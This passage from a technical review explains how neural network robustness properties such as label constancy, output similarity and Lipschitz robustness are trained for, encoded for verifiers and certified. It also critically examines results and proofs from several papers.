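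Training for certified accuracy still greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the study searched for networks with at least 40% ordinary and 25% certified accuracy. These minimums are not results, but they indicate what counts as an interesting trade-off in this field.

### Training for a Lipschitz bound

The sampled DL2 loss from the common scheme can also be used to train for Lipschitz robustness. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues used it with L = 0.3 to train the controller of a glider drone, whose outputs lie between 0.181 and 0.193. The share of test inputs on which an attack found no violation rose from 0% to 72% with DL2 and to 94% with fuzzy logic. The typical prediction error also rose, from 3% of the output range to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic.

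This loss only covers the points the search visits. For example, if Early's logit fell over a distance of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the loss at x = 1 with L = 1.5 would still be 0, although the network would satisfy the Lipschitz bound only with L of at least 1,500. A bound derived from the weights holds for every pair of inputs, including inputs outside the training data.

Multiplying the layers' factors gives such a bound. For Euclidean distances, the factor of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, so if that value is at most 1 in every layer, the whole network is Lipschitz with L = 1. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to achieve this, which differ in whether the constraint acts on the loss, the layers or the optimiser.

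A penalty adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix and the norm sums the squares of all entries. The penalty is 0 when W is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone is the same as a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. For example, a single weight of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But during training, the prediction loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few correction steps after each update, so the constraint holds only approximately. If each of ten layers has a factor of 1.02, the product of the factors is about 1.22.

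Projection corrects the weights after each update. If a weight matrix can stretch a vector by up to a factor of 3 and the limit is 1, dividing the matrix by 3 brings it back within the limit.

Layers whose Lipschitz constant is bounded by construction do not need the correction. Gradient descent changes a matrix θ of free parameters, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weights that the layer uses. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation by the angle θ₂₁ − θ₁₂, which preserves lengths for any values of the four parameters. The formula adds computation to every training step, but for most of these layers the final weights can be stored, so using the trained network takes no more computation than usual.

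The optimiser can also enforce the constraint by starting from orthogonal matrices and moving only within the set of such matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution kernels.

A constant network also satisfies L = 1, so training must produce large margins as well. For Euclidean output distances, the margin certificate requires a seed margin above √2·L·ε, which suggests the loss

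max(√2·L·ε − margin at the seed, 0)

This is also the DL2 loss for the comparison "√2·L·ε ≤ margin". It needs no search, because it uses only the seed's logits and the known L. For ε = 1 and a margin of 2, the loss is 0.12 for Gradual (L = 1.5), 6.49 for Late (L = 6) and 19.2 for Early (L = 15). Other versions subtract an offset from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, or add an extra class that has the highest logit whenever the margin is too small.

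Brau and colleagues show the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which dropped to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Their survey does not rank the methods, because the best choice depends on the architecture, the available memory and the target radius. It reports that some loss settings that improve certified accuracy at large radii reduce ordinary accuracy more. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8% in some cases, and doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised it by about 5%.

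A Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs also restricts the network where robustness isn't needed, and it limits which functions some architectures can represent. Plain ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers cannot compute the absolute value |x| with its full slope of ±1. Networks whose layers sort their values instead of applying ReLU can. Adding each layer's input back to its output lets ReLU networks approximate any scalar function with L = 1 on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Modified versions do, but Brau and colleagues know of no such model with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

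## Giving each property to a verifier

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so the user gives it the negation of the property. The property holds at a seed if no input in the ball satisfies the negation.

Most verifiers work with linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant. In the maximum norm, 2n of these inequalities describe the ball: x̂_j − ε ≤ x_j ≤ x̂_j + ε for each of the n inputs. A Euclidean ball has a curved boundary, so linear inequalities can only approximate it.

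### What counts as a violation

Label constancy fails if another class scores at least as high as the correct class y:

N(x)_i ≥ N(x)_y for some i ≠ y

With m classes, this is an "or" of m − 1 comparisons, which a verifier can check one at a time. For ten digits, Vehicle sends the solver Marabou nine queries per image, one for each wrong digit. The image passes if no query has a solution.

Output similarity compares each score with its value at the seed. Because the seed is fixed, one run of the network gives N(x̂), and the query can treat these scores as constants. A violation is a score that rises or falls by more than δ:

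N(x)_i − N(x̂)_i > δ or N(x̂)_i − N(x)_i > δ, for some i

There are 2m of these comparisons, or 20 for ten classes.

Lipschitz robustness is more complicated because the allowance, L·max_j |x_j − x̂_j|, depends on the input. A number exceeds a maximum only if it exceeds every element, so a violation in which score i rises has to satisfy, for every input j,

N(x)_i − N(x̂)_i > L·(x_j − x̂_j) and N(x)_i − N(x̂)_i > L·(x̂_j − x_j)

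Each of the m scores can rise or fall, which gives 2m cases, and each case needs 2n inequalities.

| Property | Cases joined by "or" | Inequalities in each case | Ten classes and 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label constancy | m − 1 | 1 | 9 cases of 1 |
| Output similarity | 2m | 1 | 20 cases of 1 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 2m | 2n, mixing inputs and outputs | 20 cases of 1,568 |
| Minimum confidence | 1 | 1, but not linear | no exact linear form |

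The Lipschitz inequalities are linear, but each contains both an input and an output, and some tools take input and output constraints separately. Extra layers can compute the input's distance from the seed and pass it on as another output, so that the inequalities involve only outputs. Since |a| = a + 2·ReLU(−a) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), this takes 1,567 additional ReLUs for 784 pixels. It reduces the query to 20 comparisons but makes the network harder to analyse.

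### Solving Early by cases

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Each ReLU is also linear once we know whether it is on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Early has two ReLUs, so there are four on/off combinations. For each one, the solver checks whether any input in the ball violates the property. The table shows these checks for label constancy, output similarity with δ = 1.5 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 1.5.

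| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.1) | Inputs | A's logit | Logit ≤ 0 | Shift > 1.5 | Shift > 1.5·\|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 2 | never | never | never |
| on | off | 0 to 0.1 | 2 − 15x | needs x ≥ 0.133 | needs x > 0.1 | every x above 0 |
| on | on | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 | never | never | every x below 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – | – | – |

Label constancy and output similarity hold because any input that would violate them in the second row lies outside that row's range. Lipschitz robustness fails, for example at x = 0.05, where the logit has fallen by 0.75 but the bound allows a change of only 0.075.

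A network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k on/off combinations, which is over a billion for 30 ReLUs. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing bounds first. If the seed were 0.6 and ε were 0.4, x would lie between 0.2 and 1, and both ReLUs would always be on, so no split would be needed. Bounds can also settle the property directly, as the interval [0.5, 2] does for Gradual's logit. For Early, the interval calculation gave a lower limit of −13, which doesn't prove the property, but one split at x = 0.1 is enough to prove it. Below 0.1 the second ReLU is off and the interval is [0.5, 2], and above 0.1 both ReLUs are on and the logit is exactly 0.5.

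### Replacing softmax with a margin

Minimum confidence fails if p_y(x) < η. With three or more classes, this condition compares sums of exponentials, and the boundary between passing and failing logits is curved. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace the confidence with a margin. Let g be the logit of one class minus the largest other logit. The relations between margin and confidence derived earlier put the confidence in that class between two limits:

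1 / (1 + (m − 1)·e^(−g)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

To guarantee a confidence of η, it is enough that the left side is at least η, which means

g ≥ κ, where κ = ln((m − 1)·η / (1 − η))

The solver then looks for an input with N(x)_y ≤ N(x)_i + κ for some i ≠ y. This is the label constancy query with κ added to each of its m − 1 comparisons.

For ten classes and η = 0.6, κ is 2.60. If the query has no solution, every input in the ball has a confidence above 60%. If it has a solution, the right-hand bound shows only that some input is misclassified or has a confidence of at most 93.1%. For example, if the correct class has a confidence of 90% and a single rival has almost all of the rest, the margin is 2.20. This is below κ, so the query has a solution even though the input meets the 60% threshold.

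A reported counterexample is therefore only a candidate, and the user has to run the network on it to find its true confidence. A second query with the smaller margin ln(η / (1 − η)), here 0.41, produces only genuine counterexamples, because any input with a margin below 0.41 has a confidence below 60%. If the first query fails and the second finds no counterexample, the two queries don't settle whether the property holds.

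With two classes, m − 1 = 1, so the two margins are equal and the encoding is exact. Gradual, Early and Late each have a smallest margin of 0.5, so all three pass at η = 0.6, which requires a margin of 0.41, and fail at η = 0.7, which requires 0.85.

Relaxed robustness, which ignores misclassifications with a confidence below τ, needs the bounds the other way round. The query must not miss any misclassification at or above τ, and each of these has a margin of at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)). With κ now set to that value, the violation is

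for some wrong class i: N(x)_i ≥ N(x)_j + κ for every j ≠ i

(The printed formula excludes the network's label for x instead of its label for the seed. This must be a slip, since no other class could then lead by κ.) For τ = 80%, κ is 1.39. If the query has no solution, the ball contains no misclassification with a confidence of 80% or more. If it has a solution, that solution is a misclassification, but its confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 30.8% for ten classes, 8.7% for the 43 German traffic signs and 0.4% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection.

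#### Where the replacement breaks down

The margin is undefined at a threshold of τ = 100% because the fraction inside the logarithm has a denominator of 0. At τ = 50%, the margin for relaxed robustness is 0, and the query is the same as for label constancy. A failed query then guarantees only a confidence of at least 1/m, which the top class always has. Below 50%, the margin would be negative and the proof no longer applies, so the encoding cannot express a rule such as "ignore errors with a confidence below 30%".

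Smoothness limits the confidence in the seed's label from both sides. If the seed's confidence is C and the tolerance is τ, the encoding requires

ln((m − 1)·(C − τ) / (1 − C + τ)) < g < ln((C + τ) / (1 − C − τ))

If C + τ is 1 or more, the right logarithm is undefined, but that half of the condition can be dropped because the confidence cannot exceed 1. Likewise, if C − τ is 0 or less, the left half can be dropped because the confidence cannot fall below 0.

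A more serious problem arises in between, where the two bounds on the margin can contradict each other. For ten classes, a seed confidence of 51% and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the margin would have to be both above 1.83 and below 0.45, which is impossible. Even a network with constant outputs therefore fails, with the seed itself as the counterexample. At this tolerance, the encoding rejects every ten-class seed with a confidence of 86% or less. Afzal and colleagues report that almost 99% of their digit and traffic sign benchmarks violated smoothness, and they conclude that these networks are highly unsmooth. But every digit seed had a confidence below 57%, so at tolerances of 5 and 10 points it would have failed regardless of the network's outputs around it.

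#### Other ways to handle confidence

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, by Athavale and colleagues, had already bounded softmax in 2024. It applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to g − ln(m − 1) and to g, which gives the same two bounds as above. Afzal and colleagues argue that their own approximation can be tighter, but they compare Athavale and colleagues' lower bound with the user's threshold, which is not a bound on softmax. The practical difference is that a fixed margin leaves only comparisons between pairs of logits, which any verifier can handle, while the earlier method was designed for constraint-based solvers.

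A different definition of confidence makes the approximation unnecessary. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) study networks that consist of logic gates. Each class has a block of output bits, its score is the number of 1s in the block, and its confidence is that score divided by the sum of all scores. If a class scores 30 and all the scores sum to 50, its confidence is 60%. Requiring a confidence of at least 60% is therefore a linear condition on the scores. They encode such thresholds exactly for a solver of Boolean formulas and use them in a global property that compares pairs of inputs, on small networks for tabular data.

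### Moving the property into the network

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, has a standard property format called VNN-LIB. The format accepts any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities, but Afzal and colleagues note that most verifiers are optimised for queries that use only one of the two. Relaxed robustness uses both, so they append a few layers to the network to evaluate the query. The verifier then only has to compare one output with a constant.

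A plain "and" is simple. If every inequality has the form e ≤ 0, the sum of ReLU(e) over all of them is 0 exactly when all of them hold. An "or" of several "and"s is harder, because a true "and" produces a 0 and the "or" needs a positive signal. The added layers therefore reverse the signal in between, using a small positive slack s. For "(e₁ ≤ 0 and e₂ ≤ 0) or (e₃ ≤ 0 and e₄ ≤ 0)", they work as follows:

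1. For each "and", compute c = ReLU(e₁ + s/2) + ReLU(e₂ + s/2), with e₃ and e₄ for the other pair. If both inequalities hold, c is at most s.
2. Reverse the signal by computing ReLU(2s − c). This is at least s whenever c is at most s.
3. Add the two results to get the final output.

Every input that violates the property gives a final output of at least s. If the verifier proves that the output stays below s throughout the ball, the property holds.

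The converse is only approximately true. If both "and"s narrowly fail with c = 1.5s, each contributes 0.5s and the output still reaches s. Afzal and colleagues prove that in every such false alarm, all inequalities in at least one "and" hold up to an error of 2s. Their experiments used s = 0.0001, so the error is at most 0.0002 on the scale of the logits. A smaller slack would reduce the error, but the results become unstable when the slack is below the solver's numerical precision.

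The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the formula. The obvious alternative, rewriting the formula as an "or" of "and"s, can make it exponentially longer.

### Results on 8,870 benchmarks

Afzal and colleagues evaluated the method on 8,870 benchmarks, each a network paired with a property. They took the networks from VNN-COMP, and the largest has 138 million parameters. Their main solver was αβ-CROWN, which combines attacks, bounds and case splits. It ranked first in VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024.

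The table compares label constancy with Leino and Fredrikson's variants, which depend only on the order of the scores. The results cover 395 benchmarks, 90 on digits and 305 on CIFAR-10, with k = 2.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label constancy | 71.7% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Top-2 robustness | 54.5% | 13.4% | 32.1% |
| Relaxed top-2 robustness | 58.5% | 9.4% | 32.2% |
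| Affinity robustness | 59.0% | 11.4% | 29.6% |

Label constancy implies relaxed top-2 robustness. It also implies affinity robustness here, because every class belonged to at least one permitted group. Both properties must therefore hold on at least 71.7% of the benchmarks, but the solver proved each on fewer than 60%. The queries for these weaker properties combine "and" with "or" and need more added layers, which probably explains the extra timeouts. It makes sense to check label constancy first and try a weaker property only on the seeds that fail or time out.

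The loss came entirely from the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, timeouts rose from 13.4% for label constancy to 39.3% for relaxed top-2 robustness. On the small digit networks, timeouts fell from 10.0% to 7.8% and the share of proofs rose from 70.0% to 82.2%.

For relaxed robustness, the researchers used thresholds of 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. As the threshold rose, the solver found more proofs and fewer counterexamples, as expected, and timed out less often. No digit query timed out at 80% or above. On the 18 ImageNet benchmarks, the solver proved label constancy for six, found a counterexample for one and timed out on eleven. At the 90% threshold, it proved relaxed robustness for the network with the counterexample, but the same eleven benchmarks timed out at every threshold.

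For strong robustness, which combines label constancy with a minimum confidence, Afzal and colleagues considered seeds with a confidence of at least 57.5% and required 30%, 35% or 40% throughout the ball. Higher requirements produced more counterexamples but hardly affected the running time. The digit seeds all passed trivially, so the researchers repeated the digit test with a seed threshold of 22% and requirements of 15%, 17% and 20%. At 17% and 20%, the only passes were trivial. This may be partly due to the encoding. For ten classes, it turns a required confidence of 20% into a margin of 0.81, while a seed with a confidence of 23.2% has a margin of at most 1, which leaves little room for change.

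The researchers also compared their added layers with encoding each property directly in Marabou. They used only the digit networks, because Marabou ran out of memory on many CIFAR-10 benchmarks. αβ-CROWN with the added layers performed best, possibly only because it is the stronger solver. Marabou also timed out less often with the added layers than with the direct encoding, and that comparison isolates the effect of the encoding.

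### How hard the properties are in theory

In the worst case, label constancy, output similarity and Lipschitz robustness are about equally hard to verify. Wurm proves that all three are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks in the maximum norm. A property is in co-NP if every violation has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a list of which ReLUs are on, together with the inequality that fails. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether any input fits both the list and the failed inequality. For Early's Lipschitz violation, the evidence is that the first ReLU is on, the second is off, and the logit falls too far.

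Finding a violation is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is co-NP-complete. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in its class, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time on every network. Wurm's definition of output similarity requires a shift strictly below δ, but one of the proofs uses δ = 0, which no network could satisfy, so the bound has to be read as "at most δ".

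The hardness proof translates into a network the 3-SAT problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies n clauses at once, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Each variable becomes an input. All inputs are 1/2 at the seed, and a ball of radius 1/2 reaches 0 (false) and 1 (true). The network outputs 0 at the seed and n at any corner of the ball that satisfies all clauses. If no assignment satisfies them all, the output never exceeds n − 1. A verifier that could decide output similarity with δ = n − 1/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT. For Lipschitz robustness, Wurm sets L = 2n − 1, which allows the output to change by the same n − 1/2 at the edge of the ball.

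The printed argument for Lipschitz robustness has a gap because it relies on the output growing linearly from the seed to the edge. Each clause adds up its three values and caps the sum at 1, so a clause with several true parts reaches the cap earlier. The eight possible clauses over three variables give a counterexample. No assignment satisfies all eight, yet the network violates Lipschitz robustness. At a distance of 1/4 from the seed, towards the corner where all variables are true, the output is 5.5, while L = 15 allows only 3.75. Wurm's conclusion still holds, because the proof can be repaired by using the largest of the three values instead of the capped sum. If the puzzle has no solution, the output is then at most 2(n − 1) times the distance, which is within the allowance, and a satisfying corner still gives n.

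The layers that convert label constancy and output similarity into each other let a tool for either property check the other, in principle. Wurm leaves open whether Lipschitz robustness is also co-NP-complete in the sum norm. For Euclidean distances, the constraints are no longer linear, and the proof that the problems lie in co-NP does not apply.

### What the tools accept

Software limits can matter more than this theory. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* trained a drone controller for Lipschitz robustness, and the researchers wanted to verify the same property. The network has only six inputs, eleven hidden nodes and one output, and the exact query would have just 2 cases of 12 linear inequalities each. But the researchers could not include the input distance in the query they sent to Marabou through Vehicle, so they checked instead that the output shifts by at most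 L/ε anywhere in the ball.

The check is much weaker than Lipschitz robustness. With L = ε = 0.01, Lipschitz robustness allows a shift of L·ε = 0.0001 at the edge of the ball, but the check allows L/ε = 1. At ε = 0.001 and L = 0.00001, where the check allows 0.01, the ordinary network passed at 17.0% of the training points and the adversarially trained one at 23.9%. With L ten times larger, the figures were 98.5% and 99.7%. The printed specification also tests only whether the output falls too far, and it appears to measure the fall from the output stored in the training data. Some of the failures may therefore be prediction errors rather than signs of instability.

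Marabou also allowed a network to appear only once per query, so the researchers combined two copies of the controller into one network with twice as many inputs and outputs. A global property that compares two free inputs needs this workaround, but a local property does not, because the seed's scores are constants.

Vehicle's tutorial gives the same warning about single occurrences and adds that Marabou handles only linear arithmetic, so a specification with Euclidean distances may compile but not run. These limits are as of 2025, when Marabou's support for properties that compare several outputs was under development, so it is worth checking a tool's current version before weakening a property to fit it.

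### Certification without a solver

Brau and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the property holds for a given ε, from certification, which returns a safe radius. A complete verifier can also find a radius by repeatedly halving the range of candidate radii, but each step requires a full verification run. A known Lipschitz bound makes this search unnecessary.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a program that applies the margin certificate for Euclidean distances in two stages:

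1. Once per network, it bounds how much each layer except the last can stretch a distance, and multiplies these factors. For each pair of classes, it multiplies the result by the length of the difference between their two rows of weights in the last layer. This bounds the rate at which the gap between their logits can change.
2. For each seed, it checks that the top class leads every other class by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

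The program therefore bounds logit differences directly. For Gradual, it again gives the exact radius of 1.333. For Early, the Euclidean factors of the two layers are √2 and 15√2. Their product is 30, so the certified radius is 0.067, half the radius that the true rate would give.

The method of computing each layer's largest singular value matters because an underestimate would make a certifier overstate the safe radius. Power iteration, a common choice, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and approaches the value from below, so stopping too early gives an underestimate. For the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, one step from the vector (1, 1) gives 2.24, although the true value is 3. The verified program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, 3.16 in this example. It then multiplies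 the transposed matrix by the matrix, repeats the calculation on the product and takes the square root of the result, which gives 3.009. One more round gives 3.0001.

#### Faults in an earlier certifier

The same paper reports three faults in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released with their globally robust networks in 2021. Two were programming errors, and the third came from floating-point arithmetic.

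One error affected networks with small weights. The researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but the certifier computed far too small a Lipschitz constant. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

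The other error was that the certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although the smallest change can break such a tie. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input that makes every score zero. The researchers found such inputs for digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 networks.

The floating-point fault appears with weights around 10^(−38). A network with the logits (wx, −wx) changes its label at x = 0 for any positive w, but when w is this small, the certifier rounds the Lipschitz constant to 0, which would mean that the output never changes.

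The researchers wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The replacement computes with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the certificate, and the proofs rule out all three faults. The table compares the share of test images it certified with the share certified by the earlier, unverified program. Both programs ran on the same networks, which the researchers had trained to have small Lipschitz bounds.

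| Dataset | ε | Certified by the verified program | Certified by the earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% |

On these networks, the proof of correctness lowers the certified share by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the digits, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images could be robust, so the certified share is also close to the true share. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

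The program supports only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, so rounding inside a deployed network could still change a certified label.

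## What training for one property does for the others

The implications between the four properties apply when a network fully satisfies a property, but training rarely produces such a network. Researchers therefore have to measure whether training for one property also brings a network closer to the others, and the result depends heavily on the measure they use.

### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues define three measures for a property on a dataset:

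- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of seeds for which a verifier proves the property throughout the ball.
- **Constraint security** is the share of seeds for which a given attack, usually PGD, finds no violation.
- **Constraint accuracy** is the share of uniformly random points in the balls at which the property's condition holds, averaged over the seeds.

Constraint accuracy differs from prediction accuracy, which is the share of seeds that the network labels correctly. *DL2*, by Fischer and colleagues, uses the term "constraint accuracy" differently, for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security.

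If the property is proved for a seed, that seed counts in full towards all three measures, so constraint satisfaction can't exceed the other two on the same seeds. Either security or accuracy can be higher, since an attack can miss a violation that a random point hits.

Late shows how far the measures can differ. On a ball of radius 1.1, its label changes at x = 1.083, so label constancy fails and the seed's constraint satisfaction is 0. But the wrong label covers only 0.8% of the ball, so constraint accuracy is 99.2%. Sampling twenty random points finds the violation 14% of the time. Running twenty gradient searches from random starting points to reduce the margin finds it 97% of the time, because any search that starts above x = 0.75 reaches it.

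The gap between the worst-case shift and a typical random one grows with the number of input dimensions. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each unit of change in any of 784 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The worst perturbation raises every pixel by 0.1 and shifts the score by 78.4. In a uniformly random perturbation, most of the changes cancel and the shift has a standard deviation of only 1.6, so random sampling will almost never get near the worst case.

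Casadio and colleagues didn't discuss constraint accuracy further because it was 100% for output similarity and over 98% for their version of minimum confidence. On ordinarily trained networks, a verifier could prove output similarity for only one image in 200 on one of their datasets and for none on the other. Flinkow and colleagues found in 2025 that an ordinary digit network met the output similarity condition at 85.6% of random points but withstood the attack on only 0.5% of the images. Their ordinary drone controller met the Lipschitz condition at 57.8% of random points and withstood the attack on 0% of inputs.

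Constraint accuracy estimates how often random noise would cause a violation. This is useful if real disturbances resemble uniform noise, but it provides little information about attacks or the worst case.

### The first cross-property experiment

In an early study, Casadio and colleagues trained networks for several of these properties and used a verifier to check each network for the others. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, and a reduced version of the German traffic sign dataset, which has 48 × 48 greyscale images. Both datasets have ten classes.

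Each dataset had four networks: one trained with only the ordinary prediction loss, and three trained with an added DL2 loss, one each for minimum confidence, output similarity and Lipschitz robustness. Every network had one hidden layer, with 100 neurons in the attack experiments but only 30 in the verification experiments, to make verification feasible. The radius was ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, and the other thresholds were η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. The verifier Marabou checked 200 test images per dataset.

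The table shows constraint satisfaction in percent. Each column after the second stands for one way of training.

| Property checked | Dataset | Ordinary | Minimum confidence | Output similarity | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label constancy | Clothing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Label constancy | Traffic signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Output similarity | Clothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
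| Output similarity | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | Clothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The networks trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied output similarity more often than the networks trained for output similarity. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one, and they recommend Lipschitz training for verifying output similarity.

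### A tolerance ten times looser

The thresholds make this conclusion less certain. L = 10 allows the output to shift by only 1 at the edge of the ball, a tenth of δ, so the Lipschitz networks could exceed that bound by a factor of ten and still pass the similarity check.

The training losses had the same imbalance. If a perturbation at the edge of the ball shifts the scores by 8, the DL2 loss for output similarity with δ = 10 is 0, while the Lipschitz loss is 7. The output similarity loss therefore does not push shifts well below 10, and any violation that PGD misses during training may show up in verification.

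The difference between 65.8% and 100%, or between 24% and 97%, could thus come from the stricter limit alone. Testing this would require a third network trained for output similarity with δ = 1, which Casadio and colleagues did not include. If that network did as well as the Lipschitz network, the benefit would come from the stricter limit and not from making the allowance proportional to distance.

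The contrast between 100% and 0% in the Lipschitz networks has a similar explanation. If a network is linear in the ball, the steepest rate of change of a score in the maximum norm is the sum of its absolute slopes over all pixels. Output similarity with δ = 10 requires this sum to be at most 100, while Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 requires it to be at most 10. A network with a sum of 50 at every image would therefore always satisfy output similarity but never Lipschitz robustness. With matched thresholds, the two properties would be equivalent for this network.

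The limit of 10 is also strict in itself. It allows an average absolute slope of 0.013 per pixel over 784 pixels, and only 0.004 over the 2,304 pixels of a traffic sign image.

The encoding of the query may also explain the row of zeros. At the seed, both the distance and the shift are 0, so if the query searches for a shift of *at least* L times the distance, the seed is a solution and every network fails. Solvers based on linear programming generally use such non-strict inequalities, as did Katz and colleagues' earlier query for output similarity. Casadio and colleagues do not print their Lipschitz query, so this is only a suspicion, but a network with constant outputs would be a simple test. Such a network satisfies Lipschitz robustness for every L, so any reported counterexample would come from a fault in the encoding.

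### What the label results support

The label constancy rows are the most informative part of the table because label constancy does not depend on the scale of the scores. Its rise from 1.5% to 34% on clothing therefore shows that Lipschitz training did more than shrink the scores.

Casadio and colleagues note that this gain neither contradicts their theory nor follows from it. The margin certificate may explain it. The label is guaranteed to survive a shift of at most 1 if the seed's margin is above 2, but a shift of up to 10 needs a margin above 20 for the same guarantee. The Lipschitz networks did not provably reach the target of 1, but training pushed them towards a limit small enough for ordinary margins to protect the label.

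All 200 clothing images satisfied output similarity for the Lipschitz network, but 132 of them failed label constancy. The same certificate implies that each of the 132 was either misclassified from the start or had a margin of at most 20. The larger network with the same kind of training misclassified 13.4% of the test images. If the smaller network had a similar error rate, about 105 of the 132 images were classified correctly but had margins too small for δ = 10 to guarantee that the label stays the same.

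These images confirm that output similarity does not imply label constancy, and the table shows that the converse also fails. The ordinary clothing network satisfied label constancy on three images but output similarity on only one, so at least two images kept their label while their scores shifted by more than 10.

A minimum-confidence threshold of 0.52 does not imply label constancy on these networks' clamped scores. The slight improvement in minimum confidence that Casadio and colleagues report is one image on each dataset, from three to four on clothing and from one to two on traffic signs. Three successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 4.3%, so the experiment gives no evidence of an effect in either direction.

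### Missing details

The table's 65.8% entry can't be right for 200 images, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.5. It does fit 131 out of 199, so the researchers may have left out one image, perhaps because the verifier crashed or ran out of time. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, mention a time limit or say how it counted unfinished queries. One image more or less would hardly change the result.

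The absence of repeated training runs matters more, because the paper gives a single figure for each network and no measure of how much it would vary with different random starting weights. The paper also reports prediction accuracy only for the larger networks. A network with nearly constant outputs would score 100% on output similarity, so readers need the accuracy of the verified networks to interpret that figure. The larger Lipschitz network for clothing was 86.6% accurate, against 88.2% for the ordinary one, so it is unlikely that its outputs were nearly constant. For the small one, the only direct evidence is that it must have correctly labelled at least the 34% of images with proven label constancy.

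### The networks under attack

Casadio and colleagues attacked the larger networks at a range of radii and also included adversarial training. Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness always withstood attacks on output similarity and Lipschitz robustness better than networks trained for output similarity did. Adversarial training gave the best protection against attacks on output similarity and minimum confidence, with Lipschitz training close behind. Only the clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness showed some resistance to attacks on Lipschitz robustness.

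Training for minimum confidence did not improve resistance to attacks on output similarity. The paper's main text says that training for output similarity did not improve resistance to attacks on minimum confidence either, but the appendix says that it did, though less than adversarial training did.

These results have the same mismatch of thresholds as the verified ones. The verification experiments also left out adversarial training, the method that had done best under attack. The accuracy lost with adversarial training may be too great to accept anyway.

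### Verified label constancy in 2026

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks directly for label constancy, using the formula that compares the correct class's logit with every other logit. They compared their Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) with DL2, four fuzzy logics and the logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for Signal Temporal Logic (STL).

The networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two fully connected layers. The researchers trained each version from five random starts and used the same settings for every logic. They checked a fixed random subset of the test images with Marabou, allowing 30 seconds per query, and counted timeouts separately.

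The table shows average results, in percent, for handwritten digits with ε = 0.2. In the "own attack", PGD uses a loss from the logic used to train the network. In the "common attack", it uses the QLL loss against every network.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Random points | Own attack | Common attack | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
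| Four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6 | 94.6–95.3 | 92.3–94.7 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2–0.5 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
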